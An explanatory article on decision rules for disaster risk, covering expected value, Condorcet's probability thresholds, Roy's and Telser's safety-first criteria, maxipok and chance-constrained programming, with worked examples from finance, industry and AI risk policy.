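# Capping the Probability of Disaster: Safety-First Rules, Chance Constraints and Safe Minimum Standards

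## Two ways to decide about a risk of disaster

Probability caps and safety-first rules are methods for choosing between options when some could end in disaster. Investors use them to avoid ruin, conservation economists to keep a species or a soil above a critical level, and climate modellers to limit the chance of passing a given temperature. Researchers have also begun to propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). Under all these rules, the decision maker first limits how likely the disaster may be, then looks for the option with the greatest benefit within that limit. The main alternative, standard in economics and in much government policy, is to weigh the disaster and the benefits together in a single sum.

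### Expected value and its threshold

That sum, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is called the expected value. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200 has an expected value of 50 + 90 + 40, or $180. Decision theorists usually replace money with utility, a number for how much an outcome matters to the person who receives it, because a second $100,000 typically matters less than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the theory that a rational agent maximises expected utility as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality.

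For a disaster the sum reduces to a short test. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would lower its probability by d. The precaution saves d × L on average, so it is worth taking when

d × L > C.

If the precaution removes the danger entirely, d is the probability of the disaster, and the precaution is worth taking whenever that probability exceeds C / L, the expected-value threshold. A precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 200 has a threshold of 1%.

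In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the cut would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The package would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points. The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point estimate, which Shulman and Thornley argue is easy to reach but do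 not derive from data.

A threshold can also be the highest risk worth accepting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates one for AI that could transform the economy. In its baseline case, such AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and developing it is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of human extinction is below 0.28%. That figure resembles a cap, but it depends on the model's assumptions about growth, discounting and risk aversion, and changes when they do.

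### Why some people distrust the sum

An expected value is an average, but a single decision has only one outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet raised this objection in his *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités* (1784), with the example of a man who has one chance in three of winning 2 and two chances in three of winning 1. The man's expected value is 4/3, an amount he can never receive. Condorcet accepted expected value as a guide to long series of similar bets. But he thought that a reasonable man might refuse a favourable bet if the stake was large for his fortune and he could not play often enough for gains and losses to tend to even out.

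Condorcet's strongest example, from a later textbook, is a version of the St Petersburg game. A player receives 18 deniers, a small sum, and promises to pay an amount that doubles with every toss of a coin until tails comes up, for at most 36 tosses. The bargain is exactly fair by expected value, but the player has about a one in 69 billion chance of owing some 34 billion deniers. Condorcet thought that nobody in his right mind would risk a fortune on those terms.

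This problem is most severe when losses are irreversible, since a ruined merchant cannot keep trading and an extinct species cannot recover. A defender of expected utility has a good reply, which is that if ruin is much worse than the money lost, L should be larger, and the sum will then come out against the bet. This resolves the case of the 18 deniers, but the answer now depends on getting L right, and for some losses nobody knows what value to give it.

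*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head and implies a value of $10 million for a life. Government agencies get values of that kind from the extra pay people demand for slightly dangerous jobs, or from what people say they would pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000, a hundredth of the risk Jones considers. Jones supports the rough figure with an economic model, but applying values from hazardous jobs to the death of everyone is still a large extrapolation.

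Some philosophers deny that such comparisons always have an answer. Expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* gives the example of weighing the life of an 80-year-old against the life of a 10-year-old, where a definite comparison may not be possible. It adds that people may have no settled preference in such cases, rather than one they have failed to discover.

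Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because the product of a tiny d and a vast L can justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley reject one popular argument for preventing catastrophe on this ground. They argue that if the non-existence of all future generations counts as an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. So relying on the sum can look too bold about irreversible losses and too timid about remote ones.

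One old remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon proposed something of the kind, and Condorcet attacked it in *Absent*, an encyclopedia article of 1783. He pointed out that two outcomes may both be so nearly certain that the difference seems negligible, even though one is ten times as likely to fail as the other. Rounding both chances of failure to zero removes the difference that matters. He proposed instead to set a minimum probability that a court must reach before it may condemn a man, take away his property or presume him dead.

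### Excluding the dangerous options first

Condorcet's minimum is equivalent to a probability cap, because requiring at least 99% confidence that a man is guilty means allowing at most a 1% chance that he is innocent. He also applied the idea to trade. In *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, the textbook with the coin game, published in 1805 after his death, he argues that a merchant in a risky trade needs both an average profit at least equal to what safe business would bring and a sufficient probability of not losing all his funds. The calculation should show how much extra profit gives him that probability. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, finds a similar pair of conditions in Condorcet's manuscript on insurance. Losses must be sufficiently unlikely to drive the merchant out of business, and the probability that his profits repay his trouble must be very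 large and must grow the longer he trades. A high average profit does not make up for failing the first condition.

Such a rule needs a threshold probability, and Condorcet based his on risks that people already ignore. For trade he used mortality tables. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 35 higher at 65 than at 20. He divided this by 52 to get 1 in 1,820, which he considered small enough for a commercial venture. (He calls this a month's risk, but dividing by 52 gives a week's.) For criminal trials he wanted a far stricter limit. According to Daston, his ideal was the risk of drowning on the packet boat from Dover to Calais in calm weather, which people accepted without worry. Nobody had kept the statistics, so he instead used the difference in the risk of dying within a week between two close ages, and arrived at an acceptable risk of false conviction of 1 in 144,768.

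The limit for trials is about eighty times tighter than the one for trade, so the severity of the loss did affect his limits. But his method leaves out what society gains by convicting the guilty. Daston also notes that the method assumes people treat equal risks equally, and psychologists have since found that they do not, for instance when they prefer driving to flying.

Later writers turned the idea into formal rules. Under a chance constraint, the name for a probability cap in mathematical optimisation, the decision-maker excludes every option whose probability of disaster exceeds a fixed limit and chooses the most beneficial of the rest. The safety-first criterion, which the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, goes further and requires the option with the lowest probability of disaster.

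### The four-path example

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. A society can develop a new technology along one of four paths. Each has a benefit, measured in arbitrary units, and some probability of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 200 units. The benefit counts in full whether or not the catastrophe happens. Even stopping leaves a small risk, because the society's own project is not the only source of danger.

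| Path | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit | Expected loss (probability × 200) | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.1% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Slow | 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Medium | 3% | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Fast | 10% | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Medium has the highest expected value, 12 units. Applying the test d × L > C one step at a time gives the same answer. Moving from Fast to Medium costs 7 units and lowers the probability of disaster by 7 percentage points, which saves 14 units on average, so the precaution is worthwhile. Moving from Medium to Slow costs 8 units and saves only 4 on average, so it is not.

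A cap of 1% rules out Medium and Fast, whatever their benefits. It allows Slow, which is exactly at the limit, and Slow is better than Stop because it yields 10 units of benefit and Stop yields none. A society that only wants to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible chooses Stop, giving up those 10 units to lower the probability from 1% to 0.1%.

The two rules are also sensitive to different errors in the estimates. If the true loss from the catastrophe is 500 units, Slow has an expected value of 5 and Medium has 3, so the expected-value rule now favours Slow, while the choice under the cap does not change. If instead the true probability of catastrophe on the Slow path is 1.2%, the expected-value ranking hardly changes, but the cap now rules out Slow and leaves only Stop.

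### When nobody knows the probabilities

That second mistake matters because the probabilities in the example are given. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with dice, and of uncertainty (or ambiguity) when they are not. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather win it if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

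No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must give black a probability below one third. If they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must give yellow a probability below one third too. But black and yellow together make up two thirds. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they do not know.

One response is to work with a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected utility within the range. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.5% and 2% on the Slow path and between 1% and 9% on the Medium path, while the probabilities for Fast and Stop are unchanged. At the highest probability in its range, Slow is worth 6 units and Medium is worth 0, so this rule favours Slow over Fast, which is worth 5. The 1% cap can't be applied to Slow until somebody decides which end of the range to use. If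 it is the upper end, only Stop meets the cap.

When nothing is known about the probabilities, a traditional rule is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it selects Fast, because every path could end in catastrophe and on the Fast path the society at least has 25 units of benefit to set against the loss of 200. Maximin has a reputation for extreme caution, but it recommends the most dangerous path because it ignores how likely the catastrophe is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that the most rational way to decide under such ignorance, when the stakes are high, is far from clear.

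AI belongs on the uncertain side. No catastrophe on the scale that Shulman and Thornley consider has ever happened, so there are no frequencies to count, and they rely on published judgments instead. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it leads to disaster. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was 5%, though Shulman and Thornley warn that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the lack of scientific consensus does not excuse inaction, and that international law already obliges states to guard against human extinction by AI. Their argument does not provide the probability that a cap needs.

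### What "catastrophe" means for AI

A cap also needs an exact description of the event it limits. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's two worst cases for superhuman AI. In one, the power to kill everyone, for example through an AI-engineered virus, falls into the wrong hands. In the other, a superintelligent system itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Both would be existential catastrophes, which Ord defines as those that destroy humanity's long-term potential. The 2022 survey included humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment" along with extinction. A global catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's sense, at least 5 billion deaths, need not be existential, since the survivors might rebuild.

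How disaster is defined can decide whether an option passes. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 0.1% and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. A 1% cap on existential catastrophe would permit this level of nuclear risk, but a 1% cap on full-scale nuclear war would forbid it. When the four paths stand for ways of developing AI, the catastrophe is existential, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss, whether it comes from misuse or from the AI system itself.

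The period a cap covers matters just as much. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade or 0.19% per year, so the same risk exceeds a cap of 1% per decade but is well below a cap of 1% per year. The percentages in the four-path example avoid this ambiguity because each covers the whole path.

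## Safety-first rules: making disaster as unlikely as possible

Roy's criterion, written for investors, needs no cap on the probability of disaster, so the decision maker doesn't have to choose the cap's level or the period it covers. An investor first names a disaster level d, the amount of wealth below which life or business could not go on as before. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, gives bankruptcy as the typical case. The investor then picks the portfolio with the smallest probability of ending below d. How far an outcome lies above or below d makes no difference, so the rule amounts to maximising the expected value of a score that is 1 at or above d and 0 below it.

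### Roy's criterion and Chebyshev's bound

An investor needs the whole distribution of possible returns to calculate that probability exactly. Roy wanted a rule for people who know only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the mean. Browne explains in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* that Roy derived such a rule from Chebyshev's inequality.

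The argument takes a few lines. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of outcomes from the mean. If the mean is above d, every outcome at or below d lies at least μ − d away from it and so adds at least (μ − d)², weighted by its probability, to that average. If these outcomes have a total probability p, they add at least p × (μ − d)², which cannot be more than the whole variance. Therefore

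p ≤ σ² / (μ − d)².

The investor doesn't know the probability of disaster, p, but can make its upper limit as small as possible by making (μ − d) / σ as large as possible. That ratio is the number of standard deviations between the expected result, μ, and the disaster level, d.

Suppose an investor has $100,000 and considers anything below $80,000 ruin. Portfolio A has an expected final value of $105,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. Portfolio B has an expected value of $112,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. A's expected value is 2.5 standard deviations above the ruin level, so its probability of ruin is at most 16%. B's is only 1.6 standard deviations above, so its limit is 39%. An investor following Roy's rule buys A and gives up $7,000 of expected wealth.

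Those limits are far above the probabilities an investor would normally face, because they have to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, call such bounds quite conservative. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of ruin is about 0.6% for A and 5.5% for B. The ranking is the same, since a higher ratio always means a lower probability of ruin under a normal distribution. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, points out that Roy's criterion then equals the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk. The idea is also used outside finance. In *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025), a planner who wants as many people as possible to reach a minimum outcome gives each person the treatment with the highest ratio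 of this kind.

The answer depends heavily on d. If the investor can't afford any loss and sets d at $100,000, A's ratio falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.6, so the rule favours B, which is riskier by any ordinary standard. The switch comes at d = $98,000. Something similar can happen to poor farmers, according to Roumasset's *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023). A family that needs a high income to eat properly and keep its right to the land may be less likely to reach it with traditional methods than with a new technique, and in that case desperation is a reason to choose the new one. Safety-first behaviour is therefore cautious only for people who start out reasonably safe.

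Returns that are far from normal cause a different problem, because the variance counts unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose a third portfolio, C, pays $95,000 with a probability of 95% and $395,000 with a probability of 5%. It cannot end below $80,000, but the large prize gives it a standard deviation of about $65,000 and a ratio of less than 0.5. An investor who used the ratio would therefore prefer A, which can end in ruin. Atwood and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only the shortfalls below a reference income t, which is higher than d. Anyone who ends below d has missed t by at least t − d, so the probability of disaster is at most the average shortfall divided by t − d. For C, with t set at $95,000, this upper limit is zero. Pav instead adds terms to Roy's ratio to correct for the shape of the distribution.

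### Telser's cap, Kataoka's floor, and Arzac and Bawa's ordering

Later economists kept Roy's disaster level but gave more weight to expected return. In Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), the investor maximises expected return subject to a chance constraint, which caps the probability of ending below d. If returns are normal and the investor accepts a 10% chance of ending below $80,000, both A and B qualify, and the investor chooses B for its higher expected return. At 1%, only A qualifies. At 0.5%, neither does, and the rule gives no answer.

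Atwood and colleagues tried a cap of this kind on a model farm with six activities and ten observations of income. Without any limit, the best plan had an expected income of $161,088. Allowing at most a 20% chance of falling below $90,000 reduced expected income to $159,840, while a 10% limit on falling below $95,000 reduced it to $154,074. Limits of 0%, 5% and 10% all produced the same plan, because ten observations contain no information about probabilities below one in ten. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use past records to cap the probability of a rare disaster.

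Shinji Kataoka's 1963 version fixes the probability of disaster and lets the disaster level vary. An investor who tolerates, say, a 5% chance of falling below some floor chooses the portfolio with the highest floor. This floor is closely related to value-at-risk. If returns are normally distributed, A's floor is about $88,600 and B's is $79,100, so the investor chooses A. With a 30% tolerance, A's floor is $99,800 and B's is $101,500, so the investor chooses B.

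Arzac and Bawa (1977), in *Portfolio Choice and Equilibrium in Capital Markets with Safety-First Investors*, order the investor's aims lexicographically, so the second aim matters only when portfolios tie on the first. Hyung and de Vries (2005), in *Portfolio Selection with Heavy Tails*, express this rule as a safety score, which is 1 if the probability of disaster p is no higher than the accepted level and 1 − p if it is higher. The investor chooses the portfolio with the highest score and breaks ties by expected wealth. This gives Telser's answer when some portfolios are safe enough and Roy's when none is. In the 0.5% case above, where no portfolio meets a plain cap, the investor chooses A.

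The table applies each rule to A and B, assuming normal returns.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of ending below $80,000 | A |
| Lowest chance of ending below $100,000 | B |
| Highest expected value, with at most a 10% chance of ending below $80,000 | B |
| Highest expected value, with at most a 0.5% chance of ending below $80,000 | None |
| Safety score with an accepted level of 0.5%, then expected value | A |
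| Highest floor, with a 5% chance of ending below it | A |
| Highest floor, with a 30% chance of ending below it | B |

In ordinary investing, capping the probability of disaster differs less than it seems to from the usual method of weighing mean against variance. Arzac shows that when returns are normal, both methods draw on the same set of efficient portfolios. They diverge for disasters far out in the tail of a distribution, where the normal curve is a poor guide.

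### Giving up any gain for a smaller risk

An obvious weakness of Roy's pure rule is that no benefit, however large, can justify even a tiny increase in the probability of disaster. Suppose that, in the four-path example, Slow carried a 0.101% probability of catastrophe instead of 1%, and a benefit of 10,000 units instead of 10. Stop carries a 0.1% probability and has no benefit. Roy's rule would still require Stop, and the society would give up 10,000 units to reduce the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

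*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this preference as an axiom for AI systems that must put safety first. If two lotteries have only safe outcomes, adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to one of them makes it worse than the other, even if it was much better before. This breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that if a large prize is better than a small one, and the small one is better than disaster, then some mixture of the large prize and disaster is exactly as good as the small prize. Under the safety-first axiom no such mixture exists, because the agent prefers the large prize when it is certain and the small prize when there is any chance of disaster.

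Critics can fairly say that nobody lives by this rule, since people drive to work and accept small risks of death for modest pay. A defender might answer that some disasters are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Even so, almost every decision under the rule depends on the estimated risk, and a difference in the fifth decimal place of that estimate is usually noise.

Safety-first rules can lead to extreme portfolios. Jansen, Koedijk and de Vries (2000) applied one to American stocks and bonds, using monthly returns from 1926 to 1992. When the accepted probability of disaster was 0.0625%, the rule put all the money into bonds. Hyung and de Vries trace such all-or-nothing results to an approximation that counts only the asset with the fatter tail, meaning the one whose extreme losses are more common. Here that asset is stocks. The approximation holds only as losses grow without limit,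 and at any realistic size of loss the thinner tail of bonds matters too.

Their formula shows why adding a small share of stocks can make a bond portfolio safer. Suppose that a disastrous loss has a probability of 1% for an all-stock portfolio and 0.2% for an all-bond one, that stock and bond returns are independent, and that the tails fall off with exponents of 3 for stocks and 3.5 for bonds. A portfolio with 10% in stocks then has a disaster probability of about 0.1³ × 1% + 0.9^3.5 × 0.2%, or 0.14%, which is lower than with bonds alone. Part of the sacrifice in the earlier result was therefore unnecessary. But beyond the safest mix, a pure safety-first investor will still refuse any extra return that adds to the risk.

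The simplest repair is to use expected gain as a tie-break between options with equal probabilities of disaster. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has four moves on a small map. It passes up a high reward from one starting point because the way there is more dangerous, but goes for the reward from another, where both directions are equally safe. Such ties are common on a map with round probabilities, but real estimates almost never agree exactly, so expected gain would hardly ever affect the choice.

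Arzac and Bawa deliberately create ties by treating all probabilities of disaster up to an accepted level as equally safe, and Roumasset recommends the same approach for farmers. He argues that people really do choose this way, first screening out what is too dangerous and then comparing expected profits. In an application to Philippine rice growing, he concludes that fear of loss did not hold back fertiliser use, contrary to what many development economists had supposed. The drawback of the approach is an abrupt change at the accepted level. If that level is 1%, the rule ignores the difference between 0.1% and 1%, but no gain can justify going from 1% to 1.01%.

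Another approach is to allow slack, as Wray and colleagues did in a 2015 algorithm for planning with ranked aims. The decision maker accepts any option whose risk is within some margin of the lowest available. With a margin of 2.5 percentage points in the original four-path example, the lowest risk is Stop's 0.1%, so Slow qualifies, Medium does not, and the society chooses Slow. The society would not have chosen Stop, but if Stop becomes impossible, the lowest available risk rises to Slow's 1%. Medium then qualifies at 3%, and the society switches to this more dangerous path.

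### Maxipok

The best-known safety-first rule for humanity as a whole is maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it for people who want to do good impartially, and he counts any outcome without an existential catastrophe as OK. Maximising the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is the same as minimising the probability that it happens, so maxipok has the same form as Roy's rule, with existential catastrophe in place of his disaster level.

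Bostrom's reasons are different from Roy's, however. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". That is an argument from expected value, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an extended critique, makes its premises explicit:

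1. The most important decisions matter mainly through their effects on the long-term future.
2. An existential catastrophe would permanently destroy almost all the value that this future could have.
3. Futures without such a catastrophe are nearly all about equally good, and nothing people do now can lead to a future of middling value. Forethought calls this premise Dichotomy.
4. People can make a real difference to the probability of catastrophe.

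If all four hold, the only way to raise the expected value of the future by much is to make catastrophe less likely. The same effect appears in the four-path example if the loss is raised from 200 units to more than about 1,111. Stop then has the highest expected value, so maximising expected value gives the same answer as Roy's rule.

The third premise carries most of the weight. Forethought separates two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Counting catastrophe as zero, an action that changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ has a total effect of

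(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term comes from a change in the risk and the second from a change in how good survival is. Maxipok counts only the first.

Forethought's example is a decision to form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future without the government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, removing the risk adds 1 to expected value and the lock-in subtracts 5. Under maxipok, the government should be formed even though it lowers expected value by 4. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the government removed a risk of 10%, Ord's figure for AI, it would be worth having despite the 5% loss.

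### Do outcomes really divide in two?

Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought examines three reasons to think they do. One is convergence, the possibility that any good enough civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out.

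Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit, so that most decent futures come close to the maximum. But suffering seems to have no matching lower limit. If badness can grow without bound while goodness cannot, even a tiny chance of a hellish future could make human survival bad on average, which would be an argument for extinction. The last reason is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than the rest, so that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this reason, but adds that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If only some of them use their share in the best way, the future's total value could fall anywhere between nearly worthless and the best possible.

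Forethought argues that uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because an average of several possible distributions, some split in two and some not, is not itself split. This argument is weaker if the stakes are far higher in the worlds where Dichotomy is true, because those worlds then dominate the average, as Forethought partly concedes. Forethought replies that such reasoning gives ever more weight to ever more extreme theories, which leaves the expected value undefined, as in the St Petersburg game.

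Defenders of maxipok can also argue that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade in the long run. But Forethought thinks a lock-in of some values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction, for instance because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Nobody has observed such a lock-in, so this is a judgment about untested mechanisms.

When MacAskill and Assadi (2026) posted a summary, *Against Maxipok*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended the rule. One objected that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules, and a single counterexample does not settle that. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value. Those changes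 would then count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers.

The weaker claim would support maxipok in many cases, but it does not help with a loss of 5%. Moving the line does not help either. If an OK future had to have at least 97% of its potential value, the world government would have no chance of producing one, and someone following maxipok would reject it. The choice depends on where the line is drawn, as it did for the investor whose choice changed when d passed $98,000, and there is no natural place to draw the line when outcomes vary continuously.

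Another reader defended maxipok because it is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. That is a good reason for governments to negotiate over catastrophe first, even if they reject maxipok as a complete account of what matters. The argument is less useful when the proposed safeguard is itself a permanent institution, as the world government would be.

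## Chance constraints: the most benefit under a probability cap

Telser's cap for investors has a counterpart in industrial planning that grew into a general mathematical method. In the 1950s Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil, whose demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the planners first treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the weather is an opponent that knows the company's plan and does as much damage as it can. The planners dropped this approach because "clairvoyant malevolence" is a poor model of the weather.

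As a major supplier of an essential fuel, the company also had a policy of meeting all demand, but a cold enough winter could produce more demand than its resources could cover. This had happened several times, and relieving the shortages had required extraordinary measures outside the company's control. Since no plan could meet demand in every winter, the planners looked for one that would do so in almost all of them. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, treated the heating-oil problem this way, using a probability distribution for the weather and a required probability of meeting demand. A year later Charnes and Cooper, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the idea as a general method for planning under uncertainty.

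### The formula and its safety margin

The decision maker chooses a plan x before learning the value of some uncertain quantity, such as the weather. The problem is to

maximise the expected benefit of x, subject to P(violation under x) ≤ α.

A violation is the event the cap is meant to prevent, and α is the highest probability of it that the cap allows. Engineers often write the same condition as a required reliability of at least 1 − α.

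Charnes and colleagues stress that the planner doesn't have to list in advance the situations in which the plan may fail. The optimisation determines them, and they tend to be the ones that cost most to protect against. A heating-oil plan with a 1% chance of a shortage will therefore usually fail in the coldest winters, when a shortage does the most harm.

The formula also gives no credit for safety beyond the cap. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, imagine two designs for a product, one that just meets its reliability target and one that costs a penny more and never fails. A chance constraint always rejects the design that never fails, and the engineer may never notice it. Bordley and Pollock add that a company could lose in court under American product liability law for choosing the cheaper design.

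When the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the cap turns into a simple safety margin. Suppose demand for heating oil has a mean μ of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation σ of 10,000, and the company must choose a stock s. The probability of a shortage depends only on how many standard deviations s lies above the mean. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. The cap then holds exactly when

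s ≥ μ + zσ.

For a cap of 5%, z is 1.64 and the company needs about 116,400 barrels. For 1%, z is 2.33 and it needs 123,300. Similarly, an investor with a disaster level d needs expected wealth at least z standard deviations above d. Roy's ratio, (μ − d) / σ, must therefore be at least z, but it is no longer the quantity to maximise.

The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give an example with ten assets whose returns are normally distributed. Without a cap, the best portfolio has an expected return of 10.66% and a 20.3% chance of losing money. Capping that chance at 5% lowers the expected return to 7.51%. Dividing the money equally among the ten assets does worse than the capped portfolio on both measures, with an expected return of 3.41% and an 18.9% chance of loss.

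### One cap for each danger, or one for all of them

Suppose the company has 20 depots, each with the demand described above, and caps the probability of a shortage at 1% for each. These are individual chance constraints. If demand is independent across depots, the probability that at least one runs out is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A joint chance constraint would cap this combined probability instead. Similarly, a society that caps three independent dangers at 1% each accepts a combined risk of almost 3%.

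The usual way to meet a joint cap is to divide it among the depots. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related, so a cap of 0.05% at each of the 20 depots guarantees a joint cap of 1%. Each depot then needs about 132,900 barrels instead of 123,300, or roughly 193,000 more in total. If demands are independent, this is almost exactly what the joint cap requires. But if the same cold spell always hits every depot equally, the depots run out together, and a 1% cap at each would be enough.

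### Searching for the best plan

We can check four paths against the cap one by one, but a refinery schedule can have thousands of variables, so a computer has to search for the best schedule. The search is easiest when the set of acceptable plans is convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If the objective is also well behaved, a search that keeps moving to a slightly better plan will then reach the best one. Under a probability cap, the set of acceptable plans is often not convex.

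Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, give an example in which a plan must cover two uncertain requirements with a probability of at least 60%. A plan that covers 0.75 units of the first and 1.25 of the second has a 66% chance of success, and one that covers 0.5 and 1.5 has a 70% chance. The plan halfway between them, with 0.625 and 1.375, has only a 46% chance, below the required 60%, because it falls short on the first requirement in some cases and on the second in others. A search can therefore settle on a plan that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. They also note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (2026) reports that even checking whether a given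 plan meets the cap can take heavy computation.

Planners therefore use approximations such as the scenario approach, which draws many random cases, such as possible winters, and looks for the best plan that works in all of them. If the original constraints are convex for each case, so is the new problem, and ordinary software can solve it (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026). But Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, quote a formula under which a plan with 200 variables and a 1% cap needs 285,063 cases to be 99% sure of meeting the cap.

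They propose an alternative, named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, that needs no sampling. Let F be a number that is positive when the plan fails. For any positive t, e^(F/t) is greater than 1 when the plan fails and greater than 0 otherwise, so its average is at least as large as the probability of failure. Any plan that keeps this average at or below α therefore meets the cap, and the computer can choose t to make the test as lenient as possible. If F is a sum of independent risks, the average is a product of simple terms and quick to calculate. A limit on conditional value-at-risk would reject fewer plans that meet the cap, but it is often harder to compute.

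Both methods tend to be too cautious. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested them on a portfolio of 64 risky assets and cash, looking for the highest profit that the investor would have at most a 5% chance of missing. The Bernstein method gave a profit of 5.86%, which the portfolio missed in 0.2% of simulations. The scenario method, with 14,684 scenarios, gave 5.57%, which the portfolio missed in 0.1% of simulations. When they loosened the requirements until the simulated risk was close to 5%, the profits rose to 6.89% and 6.74%. No portfolio could have reached more than about 7.99%. A rule that allowed no risk would have put everything in cash and earned nothing.

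### How many clean trials a cap needs

These simulations can check the calculation, but not the distribution they draw from. Checking that requires experience, and for a rare disaster the record usually contains no failures. If the probability of disaster is p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if p were above 3/n, a run of n trials without a disaster would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this 3/n bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it when n is above 30.

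Verifying a 1% cap takes about 300 trials without a failure, and verifying a cap of one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the requirement for that cap rises to about 4.7 million. A system that meets the one-in-a-million cap will often fail the test. If its true probability of disaster is one in two million, half the cap, it has a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true probability would have to be about one in 58 million.

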